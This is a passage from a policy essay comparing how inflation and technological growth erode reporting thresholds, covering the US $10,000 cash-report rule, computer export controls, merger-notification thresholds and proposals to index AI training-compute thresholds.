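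Powell's warning also has little force as law. Two years later, he wrote the majority opinion in *United States v. Miller* (1976), which held that the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches does not protect the checks and deposit slips a customer's bank holds. His opinion in *Shultz* is more useful as evidence that two justices thought they were approving a system that left most people's banking alone. As the threshold's real value falls, more depositors could show that they had made a transaction large enough to be reported, which the customers in the 1974 case did not show.

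### The case for calling it function creep

The Treasury used dollar limits in 1972 to keep ordinary people out of the system. Its first regulations required banks to copy every check. A Treasury task force then found that investigators would lose little if banks copied only checks over $100, and an assistant secretary estimated that this would exclude 90% of personal checks. The Treasury adopted the change while the lawsuit was under way. It also deleted a clause that had let it add reporting requirements by written order. Both changes suggest that the limits helped make the system acceptable.

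The cash threshold had a similar role. The House report on the Act, quoted in Justice William Douglas's dissent, says that large cash deposits and withdrawals "under unusual circumstances" may reveal a crime. The early regulations also exempted established customers whose deposits were normal for their line of business. This evidence suggests that the system's proper activity was to identify large, unusual cash transactions.

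Most reports no longer fit that description. GAO found that at least 90% of the reports filed from 2014 to 2023 were for amounts that, adjusted for inflation, would have been too small to report in 1972. For restaurants and gas stations, the report has become a routine record of takings, much like the company gates that end up recording attendance.

The change was also hard to notice. At 3% inflation, a $10,000 threshold loses about $290 of its real value in the first year. Nobody would organize a campaign against a loss that small, but at that rate the threshold's real value halves in about 23 years. The regulations the Court reviewed also did not require banks to tell customers about a report.

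Critics sometimes add, correctly, that coverage grew without a vote, but Congress never voted on the original $10,000 threshold either. The better complaint is that no official has decided to lower the threshold's real value to $1,370 in 1972 dollars, since an official set it at $10,000 that year.

### The case against

The threshold's falling real value is not function creep under the Dutch description, because neither inflation nor the Treasury's failure to adjust the threshold added a new function or linked the reports to another system. Investigators learn roughly the same things from a cash report as they did in 1974, and for the same broad purposes.

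Koops's definition is more open to argument because it depends on when a larger quantity becomes a different kind of thing. Reporting has probably reached that point for a busy restaurant, but it has not for most individuals. People who do not run a business still rarely make cash transactions over $10,000, and most people could bank for years without appearing in a report.

Routine deposits are not new to the system either. GAO estimated in 1994 that deposits by large businesses already made up 30% to 40% of cash reports. Prices by then were about three and a half times their 1972 level, so inflation may have pushed some of those deposits over the $10,000 threshold. Even so, the estimate shows that many of the reports already covered routine deposits 30 years ago.

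The most important objection to calling this change imperceptible is that officials can see it and have the power to stop it. The $10,000 figure is public, anyone can look up the inflation rate, and auditors have counted the reports for decades.

### When is leaving a number alone a decision?

Treasury officials had looked at the $10,000 threshold even before 1972. Under the rules of 1945, financial institutions reported cash transactions of $1,000 or more in bills of $50 and above, and of $10,000 or more in any bills. In 1952 the Treasury raised the smaller amount to $2,500, in bills of $100 and above, but left the $10,000 unchanged. It revised the rules again in 1959 to simplify the form. The Treasury was therefore already keeping the $10,000 figure before the Bank Secrecy Act.

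Their successors have known about the effect of inflation too. Bills to raise the threshold have come before Congress, auditors have calculated what it would be if it had kept up with prices, and law enforcement agencies have argued for leaving it at $10,000. Someone who can change a rule, knows its effect and leaves it in place has arguably made a choice. In their definition of drift, Hacker, Pierson and Thelen apply the word to policies that people deliberately hold in place. On that view, wider coverage comes from a long series of decisions not to act.

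An effect can be function creep even if it was expected, though. *Function creep and privacy* points out that side effects can be foreseen. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, governments knowingly accepted a loss of privacy as a side effect of security measures, and people could still object that the measures went too far.

An unchanged rule is also poor evidence of what a legislature wants. If 55 of 100 members want a higher threshold but ending debate takes 60 votes, the other 45 can block a vote on the bill and the threshold stays where it is. It would also stay at $10,000 if all 100 members thought that was too low, but half would accept nothing above $20,000 and the other half nothing below $70,000. The unchanged figure therefore doesn't show whether Congress approved of the wider coverage, failed to agree on a remedy, or had other things to do.

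A useful test is whether officials could have openly adopted the result that inflation produced. Suppose the threshold had kept up with prices and stood at about $73,000 in 2023, and the Treasury then proposed cutting it to $10,000. The Treasury would have had to publish its reasons, estimate the cost to banks and answer objections. It might have succeeded, since law enforcement agencies strongly support the lower figure. Because inflation produced the same result, the Treasury did not have to justify it.

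Inaction, then, lacks a point at which anyone can challenge it. A new regulation has a text, a date and published reasons, and people who dislike it can comment or sue. American law also lets anyone petition an agency to change a rule, and a court can review a refusal, though judges give agencies a lot of leeway. If the Treasury published a reasoned conclusion that $10,000 is still the right threshold, the wider coverage would rest on a decision even if the number stayed the same. Congress ordered a review that could have produced such a conclusion, but in 2026 the Treasury still described the review as ongoing.

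### Two thresholds that officials tried to lower

In 2020, officials openly proposed lowering a different threshold. Under rules dating from 1995, financial institutions must keep information about transfers of $3,000 or more, such as the sender's name and address, the amount and the recipient's bank. A companion regulation, the Travel Rule, requires them to pass the information to the next institution in the chain. The Federal Reserve Board and FinCEN proposed lowering the recordkeeping threshold to $250 for transfers that begin or end outside the United States, and FinCEN proposed the same change to the Travel Rule. Investigators can obtain these records later, but institutions do not send them to the government automatically.

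The agencies had to defend the change in public. They argued that terrorists and drug traffickers were using small international transfers, and described the expected effects on the payments system, which the law requires them to consider. The public had a month to comment. Three days before the deadline, the American Bankers Association asked the agencies to drop the plan, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA Urges Withdrawal of Proposed Rule Lowering Reporting Threshold for Funds Transfers* (2020).

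The proposal drew nearly 3,000 comments, many of them form letters, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026). Some commenters warned that it would burden small institutions and push people who send money to their families toward services with less oversight. The withdrawal took effect on November 9, 2026, and any similar proposal would need a new round of comments.

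The agencies said they withdrew the proposed $250 threshold because six years had passed and cryptocurrency markets and the relevant law had changed. The proposal would also have clarified that the rules applied to digital currencies. Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* describes the proposal as controversial, and public opposition may have contributed to the delay. But the record establishes only that people had the chance to object and that the threshold was never cut.

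Inflation has also lowered the $3,000 threshold in real terms, without needing a proposal. Prices roughly doubled between 1995 and 2023, so $3,000 buys about half of what it did when the rules came in. Some commenters asked for an increase for this reason, but the agencies left the figure at $3,000. The proposed cut would have divided the threshold by 12. By 2023, inflation had divided the real value of the $10,000 cash threshold by about seven without a comment period on the change.

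FinCEN has had more success with its temporary orders near the southwest border, one of which ran from March 7 to September 2, 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Border Cash Transactions Now Under Stricter Federal Watch*. Businesses such as check cashers and money transmitters in the listed counties and ZIP codes had to check customers' identities and report cash transactions from $1,000 up to $10,000 within 30 days of the transaction. Businesses that broke the order risked civil or criminal penalties, as did their managers and employees.

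The order's $1,000 threshold was a tenth of the national one, so for the people it covered, the change was only slightly more drastic than the effect of half a century of inflation on the whole country. Unlike inflation, the order applied only to named places and businesses and had an end date. Still, the border orders suggest that openness offers limited protection, since FinCEN announced them and people near the border had to live with them anyway.

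### Bank reports and immigration enforcement

In June 2026, FinCEN and three banking regulators issued a joint advisory on "Non-Work Authorized Populations and their Employers," which presents both groups as a risk to the integrity of the financial system. NASCUS, an association of state credit union supervisors, lists the advisory in its *Treasury and FinCEN Proposed Rules, Comment Letters, and Summaries*. In its advisories, FinCEN typically describes warning signs and asks institutions to look for them when deciding whether to file a suspicious activity report (SAR), so an advisory can change whom banks report without changing any threshold.

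This is closer to conversion than any effect of inflation has been. Congress set up the system to find evidence of crimes, tax evasion and regulatory violations. If immigration officers use bank reports to find people who are working without permission, they are using financial surveillance to enforce a different body of law. Apart from the source of their earnings, these people's transactions may be ordinary.

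The government can point out that employers who hire workers without authorization may pay them in cash and skip payroll taxes, and that tax enforcement has been one of the Act's purposes since 1970. The word "regulatory" in the Act is also broad enough to cover many uses. Whether this is function creep depends on how agencies use the reports. A payroll-tax case against an employer fits the original purpose well, while a search for workers to deport fits it badly. The Act's broad language makes it harder to prove that an agency has gone beyond the Act's purposes, which is one reason function creep is so often disputed.

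Drift and conversion also reinforce each other. When officials find a second purpose for a database, it affects more people, and how many depends on how many are already in it. Homeland Security Investigations is among the agencies that use cash reports, so immigration investigators also have access to them. If the Treasury had raised the $10,000 threshold in line with prices, the database would hold less than a tenth as many recent reports, and any new use of them would expose far fewer people. Even if the threshold's falling real value is not itself function creep, it makes later function creep more harmful.

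### Applying the test to compute thresholds

The definitions fit AI laws less well. Koops discusses data-processing systems, and the European and state laws do create some, because developers must notify regulators about models, report serious incidents and, in some cases, submit summaries of risk. But many of the duties concern how a company tests, secures and documents its own product. When more models cross 10^25 or 10^26 operations, the main result is more regulation of companies, though regulators also collect more data.

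Companies also have weaker privacy claims than people. In *Shultz* the Court noted that the banks, as corporations, had no constitutional privilege against self-incrimination. Justice Douglas wrote in dissent that the country had previously required records only to monitor the recordkeeper or its business. He objected that the Bank Secrecy Act made banks "spy on their customers." An AI developer that reports on its own models fits the older tradition, so even his dissent gives little support to a privacy objection against compute thresholds.

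A developer can hardly miss the change, either, because it plans its training runs, counts the operations and knows when it is about to cross the threshold. A bank customer, by contrast, may never learn that a report exists. Lawmakers also expected coverage to shift. The European Union gave the Commission the power to update its threshold, and researchers have published forecasts of how many models it will cover. But nobody outside the companies knows how many models now exceed the thresholds, so it is hard to tell how far coverage has widened.

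The wider coverage fits the laws' purpose if they rest on the absolute view of risk, because the additional models then belong under the law. On the relative view, the threshold increasingly catches models outside that purpose. Even then, the rule has become less accurate without anyone putting it to a new use, so this is drift rather than function creep.

California's SB 53 offers the best argument for something closer to function creep. As computing gets cheaper, the law's basic duties can reach smaller companies, which the legislature had described and chosen to leave for later. The harm would be compliance costs rather than surveillance, but the missing decision is easier to identify than in the cash system, because the legislature said in advance that it might have to make one.

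Conversion is possible here too. The Biden administration first used 10^26 operations as a reporting threshold and then borrowed the figure for its export-license rule. It did this openly, and companies never had to comply with the export rule, so it was not function creep in Koops's sense. But it does show how readily officials reuse an existing number. The confidential reports could also attract other uses, because a summary of the risks from a company's internal models would interest trade officials and intelligence agencies as much as safety regulators. Privacy could matter more if developers' incident reports began to describe individual users, such as someone who had tried to get a model's help with an attack. There would be more of these reports as a fixed threshold came to cover more developers.

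## What happened when earlier thresholds were raised or indexed?

American presidents raised the export threshold for fast computers nearly a thousandfold between 1993 and 2002, yet ordinary business machines kept exceeding it. For company mergers, Congress raised the size at which a deal needs advance notice to the antitrust agencies and tied that figure to the growth of the economy. This kept the threshold from falling behind economic growth, but competitors began to merge more often in deals too small to report. The government could still act on exports and mergers below the thresholds, but it often lacked the information to do so.

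### A speed threshold for exported computers

Exporters needed a government license to sell powerful computers to many countries, because a machine that forecasts the weather can also help design a nuclear weapon. In 1992 the Commerce Department required a license for any computer rated above 195 MTOPS (million theoretical operations per second), according to McLoughlin and Fergusson's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006), a background report for Congress.

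MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, was an estimate of a computer's maximum speed, calculated from its design. A machine rated at 2,000 MTOPS could in theory perform two billion operations per second. The AI laws instead count the total operations in a training run.

The threshold rose to 1,500 MTOPS in 1994. From January 1996, the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers. Exporters needed no license for Tier 1, which included Japan and most of Western Europe, and could sell almost nothing to Tier 4, which included Iran and North Korea. Most of the later argument concerned Tier 3, which included China, India, Israel, Pakistan and Russia. Sales to Tier 3 needed a license above these levels:

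| Change | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

Ordinary computers kept reaching these levels because chips were improving so fast. The journalist Dan Jones pointed out that a machine with two Pentium IIIs, desktop chips rated at 1,300 MTOPS each, could in theory need approval under the 1996 rules. Apple could not freely export its Power Mac G4, launched in 1999, to countries on the control list until a higher threshold took effect in January 2000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban*.

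President Clinton had not changed the Tier 3 thresholds for three and a half years. In his *Statement on Export Controls on High-Performance Computers and Semiconductors* (1999), he warned that widely used business computers would soon exceed them, and that vendors expected to sell 5 million such machines the following year. By February 2000, ordinary chips were eight times as fast as when he chose the 1996 levels, according to the White House's *Export Controls on Computers* (2000). The civilian threshold had risen only 1.8-fold by then.

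Clinton then asked for a review every six months, and he raised the threshold three more times before leaving office. Officials chose each level by forecasting what computer makers would soon sell in bulk. In August 2000 they expected eight-processor machines rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available by early 2001, so they set the threshold at 28,000. The White House's August edition of *Export Controls on Computers* (2000) called this a realistic level "for the next six months," but Clinton replaced it after five months.

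### How Congress slowed the increases

Export license applications for these computers fell after the 1996 threshold increase, from 459 in fiscal year 1995 to 125 in fiscal year 1997, and approvals fell from 395 to 42, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998). GAO cautioned that the new rules might not explain all of the change.

The new rules also made exporters responsible for working out whether a Tier 3 buyer was civilian or military. This was especially hard in China, because sometimes only the US government had the information needed to tell. Between January 1996 and September 1997, companies exported 77 high-performance computers to China without individual licenses. Another 17 went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. An IBM subsidiary later pleaded guilty to 17 export violations and received the maximum fine, $8.5 million.

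Congress responded with new controls in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 1998. Clinton signed the act in November 1997 after twice threatening to veto it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Supercomputer Export Controls Strengthened* (1997). Exporters now had to notify the Commerce Department of any sale above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. If any agency involved objected within ten days, the sale needed a license.

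The president could raise this notice threshold, but only after sending Congress a justification and waiting six months. The justification had to cover whether foreign suppliers already sold computers between the old and new levels, all the potential military uses of such computers, and how those uses would affect national security.

The notification period kept the notice threshold out of date. When Clinton announced the increase to 28,000 MTOPS on August 3, 2000, the previous increase, to 12,500, would not take effect for another 11 days. The 28,000 threshold was due to take effect in February 2001, and by then he had announced a further increase to 85,000. Congress shortened the notification period to 60 days in October 2000, and the increase that President Bush announced in January 2002 took effect that March.

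The act also required officials to visit exported computers and confirm that they were where they should be. GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* reported that the Commerce Department had completed 104 of the 390 visits required for exports in fiscal year 1998. By January 2002, about 700 visits were outstanding. China's control over the schedule caused some of the delay, but the backlog also included computers that were no longer advanced enough to need export controls.

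By January 2001, Clinton wanted to end the controls. In a briefing published by the White House (2001), his deputy defense secretary, Rudy DeLeon, said, "Computer hardware controls are no longer effective." But the 1998 act still required them, and in May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing its provisions.

### The reasons presidents gave

Clinton's national security agencies had concluded that there was "no definitive line" between computers useful to a military and those that were not. The administration therefore based the threshold on what it could realistically control. A determined buyer can usually get a computer that shops sell by the million, so requiring a license for it may cost American companies sales without protecting anyone.

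That argument was reasonable, but it left some of Congress's questions unanswered. The justification for the August 2000 increase covered only 22 of the 172 known military uses of computers up to the new threshold, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000). Defense officials told GAO they lacked the resources for an independent review.

The evidence on availability could be weak too. To justify raising the threshold to 190,000 MTOPS, the Bush administration predicted that a server with 32 Intel processors would be widely available by early 2002, and named ten companies that would make it. For *Export Controls* (2002), GAO contacted all ten and found that only Unisys was producing one and that some of the others had no plans to. The prediction came from the computer industry, which had asked for the increase. Senior Commerce officials said they lacked the resources to assess foreign availability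 themselves.

By then, computers at or below the new threshold could meet 98% of the Defense Department's military computing needs. Engineers had designed the F-22 fighter on a supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS, about a two-hundredth of the 2002 threshold. A 2001 Energy Department report concluded that computers with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more would significantly help China's nuclear weapons designers.

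GAO and the Defense Department had an early version of the argument over whether AI risk is absolute or relative. GAO said that a computer the US government no longer found useful might still help another country's military. The Defense Department replied that export controls could keep rivals only from getting the most efficient and reliable machines.

GAO's audits make a strong case that presidents justified the increases poorly. They do not establish how much harm the increases did, because the government never completed the security assessments that would have measured it. GAO also found in 2000 that the controls were ineffective at the existing threshold, because other countries could link many uncontrolled computers together. The State Department cited linked computers as a reason for the 2002 increase, but a Defense Department analysis had concluded that they could not match a single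 high-performance machine.

### Why the government replaced MTOPS

Raising the threshold could not fix the flaws in how MTOPS measured performance. A computer's MTOPS rating depended mostly on how fast its chips ran and did not account for how quickly data moved between memory and processors. Experts at a 1997 meeting sponsored by the Defense Department found that actual performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two. The rating also applied to only one computer at a time, but by 1999 people had linked ordinary computers into systems that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the threshold Clinton set the following year.

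In 1995, a study for the Commerce and Defense Departments identified MTOPS as a poor basis for export controls. GAO recommended in 2000 that a panel of experts look for alternatives, and the Commerce Department convened one in 2004. The replacement took effect on April 24, 2006, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006). The new metric is the peak rate at which a computer adds and multiplies high-precision numbers, in trillions of operations a second, with extra weight given to a specialized design common in high-end supercomputers.

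The new threshold of 0.75 trillion weighted operations a second was also a large increase in practice. Since 2002, the Commerce Department had licensed 29 computers for countries of concern under extensive conditions, and 28 of them would no longer have needed a license. According to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), officials had not documented how they chose 0.75. The Defense Department answered that many of the 29 were already obsolete or becoming so, because computers last only three to six years.

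Presidents thus changed the threshold seven times in about nine years, while replacing a measure that the government's own study had criticized took 11.

### A merger threshold that rises automatically

Before 1976, competing companies could merge and combine their operations before antitrust officials noticed, and by then it was impractical to separate them. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 stopped this by requiring companies to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department before completing larger deals.

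The basic threshold stayed at $15 million for about 25 years. According to *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty*, an amendment passed in 2000 raised it to $50 million starting in 2001, with later adjustments, and removed a separate test based on the percentage of shares acquired. Consumer prices had roughly tripled since 1976, so the original $15 million was equivalent to about $45 million in 2000, and the amendment roughly restored the dollar threshold's original real value.

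Companies reported nearly 5,000 deals in fiscal year 2000 and about 1,200 in fiscal year 2002. Part of that drop came from the end of the dot-com boom, when companies made fewer deals of every size.

Since 2005, the merger-reporting threshold has followed gross national product, a measure of the size of the economy, and by 2025 it had reached $126.4 million. If it had followed consumer prices since 2001, it would have been roughly $90 million. The FTC announces the new figure each year without a vote in Congress. Unlike the computer thresholds, it doesn't depend on an industry forecast or a new justification for each change.

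Indexing therefore stopped the threshold from covering more deals over time, but it also kept small deals exempt from reporting. Most mergers and acquisitions now go ahead without antitrust review, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (2021). Whether that is a problem depends on how many of the exempt deals do harm. If few do, the exemption spares companies expense and delay and lets the agencies concentrate on larger cases. *Stealth Mergers* (2024) explains that this is the usual argument for it.

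### What happened to the newly exempt mergers

A merger exempt from notification can still be illegal, and the agencies can challenge it. *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann 2019) examined how enforcement and merger activity changed when the notification threshold rose.

He used a difference-in-differences design, which compares how two groups change over the same period. The groups here are the deals that the amendment exempted and the larger deals that companies still had to report. Suppose mergers between competitors rose from 100 to 130 a year among the newly exempt deals and fell from 100 to 90 among the larger ones. A before-and-after comparison of the exempt deals would give an effect of 30 extra mergers a year. The difference-in-differences estimate is 40, because it assumes that without the amendment the number would have fallen to 90, as it did among the larger deals.

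Wollmann found that, among the newly exempt deals, antitrust investigations fell to almost zero and mergers between competitors rose sharply. He attributes effectively all of the rise to companies responding to weaker scrutiny. The notification rule had apparently been deterring mergers that the agencies never had to investigate, so a count of investigations would have understated the rule's value.

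The comparison depends on the number of larger deals being a good guide to how the number of smaller ones would have changed. Wollmann acknowledges in his *Online Appendix to "Stealth Consolidation"* (2018) that his sample includes many mega-mergers, whose numbers may not rise and fall with those of much smaller deals, and he runs further checks on his main results.

Another objection, from Stapp (2019) in *New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, is that Wollmann did not show that the extra mergers reduced competition. Two competitors can merge without raising prices, especially if many rivals remain, and some mergers cut costs.

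Wollmann's later research on kidney dialysis found that mergers exempt from reporting almost completely escaped enforcement, concentrated local markets and lowered the quality of care, according to Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger*. Requiring companies to report every dialysis merger from 1996 to 2017 would have produced about $2 billion in benefits for about $10 million in costs.

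That ratio of 200 to one is unlikely to hold for most industries. Dialysis patients need frequent treatment close to home, so a small deal can leave a town with a single provider. But the same problem can arise in any local or specialized market, where a deal's price is a poor guide to how much competition it removes. ProMarket's *Antitrust Deregulation Is Undermining Innovation* (2023) reports evidence of consolidation through unreported deals in many of the other countries that relaxed their notification rules.

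These findings complicate the case for restoring a threshold's original value. Most of the newly exempt deals were too small, in real terms, to have met the $15 million threshold of 1976. Inflation had made them reportable without a decision by Congress, yet the notices still seem to have prevented some harmful mergers.

### Lessons for cash reports

Raising the $10,000 cash-report threshold to account for inflation since 1972 would restore the real value the Treasury first chose, but it could remove reports that investigators have come to rely on.

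GAO's estimates of the reports that a higher cash threshold would remove assume that customers would make the same transactions. Wollmann's results also suggest caution about those estimates, because companies changed their behavior when the merger threshold rose. Criminals who now split their deposits to stay under the cash threshold might stop splitting them if it rose, and investigators would then also lose the suspicious activity reports that splitting triggers.

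Still, raising the cash threshold would probably leave investigators less in the dark than raising the merger threshold did. After the merger threshold rose, the agencies had to find small deals themselves. If the cash threshold rose, banks would still handle every deposit and have to report suspicious ones. Investigators have also opened only about one in twenty cash reports through FinCEN's portal, so losing the average cash report would matter less than losing the average merger notice.

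Annual indexing would be harder to operate for cash reports than for mergers, because tellers and customers deal with the cash threshold every day, while companies planning a merger have lawyers who can look up the current figure. Indexing could also make structuring harder to prosecute, as investigators told GAO.

### Lessons for AI training

The computer export controls are a closer precedent for AI, but computing power is growing faster now. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models grows fivefold a year. At that rate, officials reviewing a compute threshold every six months would have to more than double it each time to keep up. If they left it unchanged for three and a half years, as Clinton did with the export threshold from 1996 to 1999, the largest training runs would grow about 280-fold in that time.

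Raising the AI thresholds late would do less damage than raising export-control thresholds late, because export controls could stop a sale, while the AI laws mostly require developers to report, test and take precautions. A delay would still burden smaller companies that lawmakers had not meant to cover, but it would not usually keep their products off the market.

Unlike MTOPS, training compute counts all the operations in a training run, so a developer cannot get under the threshold by spreading the work across many computers. But it does not account for better algorithms or distillation. The history of MTOPS suggests that replacing a flawed measure can take much longer than changing a threshold, and lawmakers could face the same delay if compute becomes a poor guide to risk.

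Officials would also need reliable information before raising a compute threshold. For the 2006 export threshold, officials could consult a public list of the world's 500 fastest known supercomputers, but GAO still objected that much of the data was self-reported. Public estimates of training compute are much less certain. The regulated companies have the best figures, so officials could come to rely on them, as the Commerce Department relied on computer makers in 2002.

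Powers to act below the threshold would only partly make up for setting it too high. The US government could block the export of a computer of any speed to a weapons program, but only if it knew who the buyer was. Antitrust agencies could challenge a merger of any size, but they rarely investigated those that companies no longer had to report. The European Commission can designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. If it raised the threshold, it would have to find the dangerous models among the newly exempt ones without the notices that developers now send.

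Changing the threshold in one jurisdiction can also cause complications in others. When the United States raised its export threshold to 190,000 MTOPS in 2002, its partners in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinates export controls, still used a threshold of 28,000. American exporters gained an advantage, and State Department officials feared that future agreements would be harder to reach. If California raised its AI threshold and New York did not, developers would still have to follow New York's lower threshold for models they offer there.

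## What could a threshold be indexed to, and what would each choice do?

An indexed threshold changes by formula to keep something else constant, such as its purchasing power or the number of models it covers. Two bills in Congress would raise the cash-report threshold to $30,000 and then adjust it for consumer prices, though $30,000 is well below what would fully make up for past inflation. A compute threshold for AI models would rise over time if it were tied to the largest training run or to the cost of training, but fall if it were adjusted for better training methods.

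### Three ways to reset the cash threshold

Fully adjusting the original $10,000 for the rise in consumer prices since 1972 would have put the threshold at about $73,000 in 2023, according to GAO. McGuireWoods' *Reducing BSA Compliance Obligations* (2025) gives nearly $80,000 for 2025, counting from 1970. The law firm words the comparison backwards, but the amount is about right. A threshold at that level would restore the real value the Treasury first chose and remove more than 90% of reports in one step.

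Even with a full catch-up, the size of the new threshold would depend on the index. The dollar value of American output grew about 22-fold between 1972 and 2023, three times as much as consumer prices. A cash threshold that followed the size of the economy, as the merger threshold does, would have passed $200,000 by 2023.

A partial increase would raise the threshold to a new figure and index it from there. The $30,000 in both bills buys about what $10,000 bought in the mid-1980s, so the bills would offset inflation since then but not the inflation of the 1970s and early 1980s. GAO's counts for 2014 to 2023 imply that a $30,000 threshold would have removed about 79% of all reports and about 74% of those that investigators opened through FinCEN's portal.

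Both bills adjust the threshold only every five years, so coverage would still grow between updates. If prices rise 3% a year, they are 16% higher after five years, and $30,000 buys 14% less. Around this level the exponent a, which describes how quickly large transactions thin out, is about 1.3. If people's habits didn't change, filings would therefore grow by a factor of

1.16^1.3 ≈ 1.21

before an increase to $35,000 brought them back down. A 21% rise every five years is a nuisance, but it doesn't accumulate.

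Officials could also ignore inflation and put the threshold where a report stops being worth its cost. One rough test divides the cost of a report by the share that investigators open. At $3.70 a report, the cost per opened report is

$3.70 ÷ 0.050 = $74 for transactions of $10,000 to $20,000

$3.70 ÷ 0.085 ≈ $44 for transactions over $72,880

The small reports cost less than twice as much per use as the very large ones, and no dollar amount stands out as a natural threshold. The type of business matters far more than the dollar amount. Agencies accessed reports from money services businesses more than six times as often as reports involving gas stations. A threshold set by usefulness would probably vary by type of customer and could be lower than $10,000 for some.

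FinCEN already does something like this near the southwest border, where certain money services businesses must report cash transactions of $1,000 or more. It reissued the order on September 2, 2026, to run through March 1, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). The new version drops the counties in California and Arizona and covers selected ZIP codes, rather than whole counties, in Texas and New Mexico.

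Usefulness is hard to turn into an automatic formula because the number of times reports are accessed is a poor measure of it, and the agencies best placed to judge it get the reports for free.

### The STREAMLINE Act and H.R. 1799

Representative Barry Loudermilk, a Georgia Republican, introduced H.R. 1799, the Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act, in March 2025. The version that the House Financial Services Committee sent to the full House a year later would change five thresholds:

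| What the threshold governs | Now | Under H.R. 1799 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash reports by financial institutions | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| Cash reports by other businesses, such as car dealers | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| Suspicious activity reports, general threshold | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Suspicious activity reports, lower threshold | $2,000 | $3,000 |
| Daily amount per customer that makes a firm a money services business | $1,000 | $3,000 |

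The Treasury and other agencies would have 180 days to revise their regulations. Every five years after that, they would adjust each figure for the consumer price index and round it to the nearest $500. The threshold for car dealers and other nonfinancial businesses is in a statute, so the bill amends it directly.

The Treasury would also have 360 days to review its reporting forms with law enforcement and industry, and to finish reviews that Congress ordered in 2020. The text gives no reason for choosing $30,000, so the new threshold would have no more stated justification than the $10,000 one it replaces.

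H.R. 1799 would raise the threshold for suspicious activity reports (SARs) from $5,000 to $10,000, so a bank that had doubts about a $7,000 deposit would no longer have to report it. This weakens one argument for the bill's higher cash threshold, that banks would still report anything suspicious. Regulators set the $5,000 threshold in the 1990s and prices have roughly doubled since, so the increase would nearly make up for inflation.

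The Senate's version is the STREAMLINE Act, which Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, John Kennedy and seven other senators introduced in October 2025. It also raises the cash threshold to $30,000 within 180 days and adjusts it every five years (Senate Banking Committee, *STREAMLINE Act*). ABA Banking Journal's *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds* (2025) lists the same SAR increases as the House bill. Unlike the House bill, the Senate bill rounds to the nearest $1,000, according to PolicySoup's *STREAMLINE Act*. With 3% annual inflation, the first adjustment would raise the cash threshold to $35,000 under either bill.

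The House Financial Services Committee approved H.R. 1799 by 30 votes to 24 on January 22, 2026, and the bill went onto the House calendar on March 19. Neither bill had passed its chamber by December 2026.

Rep. Loudermilk expects the changes to cut the compliance burden on banks and credit unions by 60% to 80% (Office of Rep. Loudermilk, *Rep. Loudermilk on Committee Advancing Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act*, 2026). The top of that range matches the likely fall in the number of cash reports. But the saving in work would be smaller, because Bank Secrecy Act compliance involves much more than cash reports.

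### What the Treasury said in 2026

In April 2026, FinCEN and several banking regulators proposed new rules for banks' anti-money-laundering programs but left the reporting thresholds unchanged. On June 9, French Hill and Warren Davidson, two leaders of the House Financial Services Committee, wrote to FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, that they were "deeply disappointed" and asked her to make higher thresholds a priority in the final rule (Hill and Davidson 2026).

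Their letter overstates the case for a higher threshold. It says GAO recommended adjusting the threshold, but GAO recommended reducing unused reports and named a higher threshold as one way to do it. The letter also cites an estimate that compliance costs the financial sector $59 billion a year, but cash reports account for only a small part of that. At $3.70 each, the 21.5 million cash reports filed in 2025 cost about $80 million, or roughly 0.1% of the total. Even at $81 each, the highest estimate banks and credit unions gave GAO, they would account for only 3%.

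Lawmakers from both parties pressed Gacki on the subject in July. She replied that the thresholds were "being discussed at the highest levels of Treasury leadership," Roland reported for the news service MLex.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee on September 15 that the Treasury was working on higher thresholds for both cash reports and SARs, based on how long a bank has known the customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). He presented this as a way to reduce the burden on community banks. *Amid protesters and a midterm, AI dominates Bessent hearing* (Williams, 2026) reports that members of both parties raised anxieties about AI at the hearing.

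A threshold based on customer tenure rests on the assumption that investigators are less likely to be interested in cash from a familiar customer. GAO's data give this some support, since agencies make the most use of reports from money services businesses, whose customers often have no account. Early regulations also exempted established customers whose deposits were normal for their line of business. Banks have rarely used later exemptions because the paperwork was harder than filing the reports, but a bank already knows when each account was opened, so its software could apply a tenure rule automatically.

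The rule would still be less simple than a single number. If two customers each deposited $15,000 at the same bank, the bank might report only one of the deposits. A shop that changed banks would count as a new customer again, and criminals would have more reason to use other people's old accounts.

No general increase had followed by late October, judging by Morrison Foerster's summary of the third quarter.

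### Following the largest training run

A frontier-relative threshold covers models whose training compute is close to that of the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning describe a version that a regulator could reset every three months. At the start of each period, the regulator would look up the largest existing model, and extra duties would apply to any new model that used at least a tenth as much training compute.

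The record for the largest training run can only rise, so the threshold never falls unless the regulator corrects an earlier estimate. A developer planning a long run can treat today's figure as the lowest it will face. This partly meets California's goal of letting companies know early whether the law covers them.

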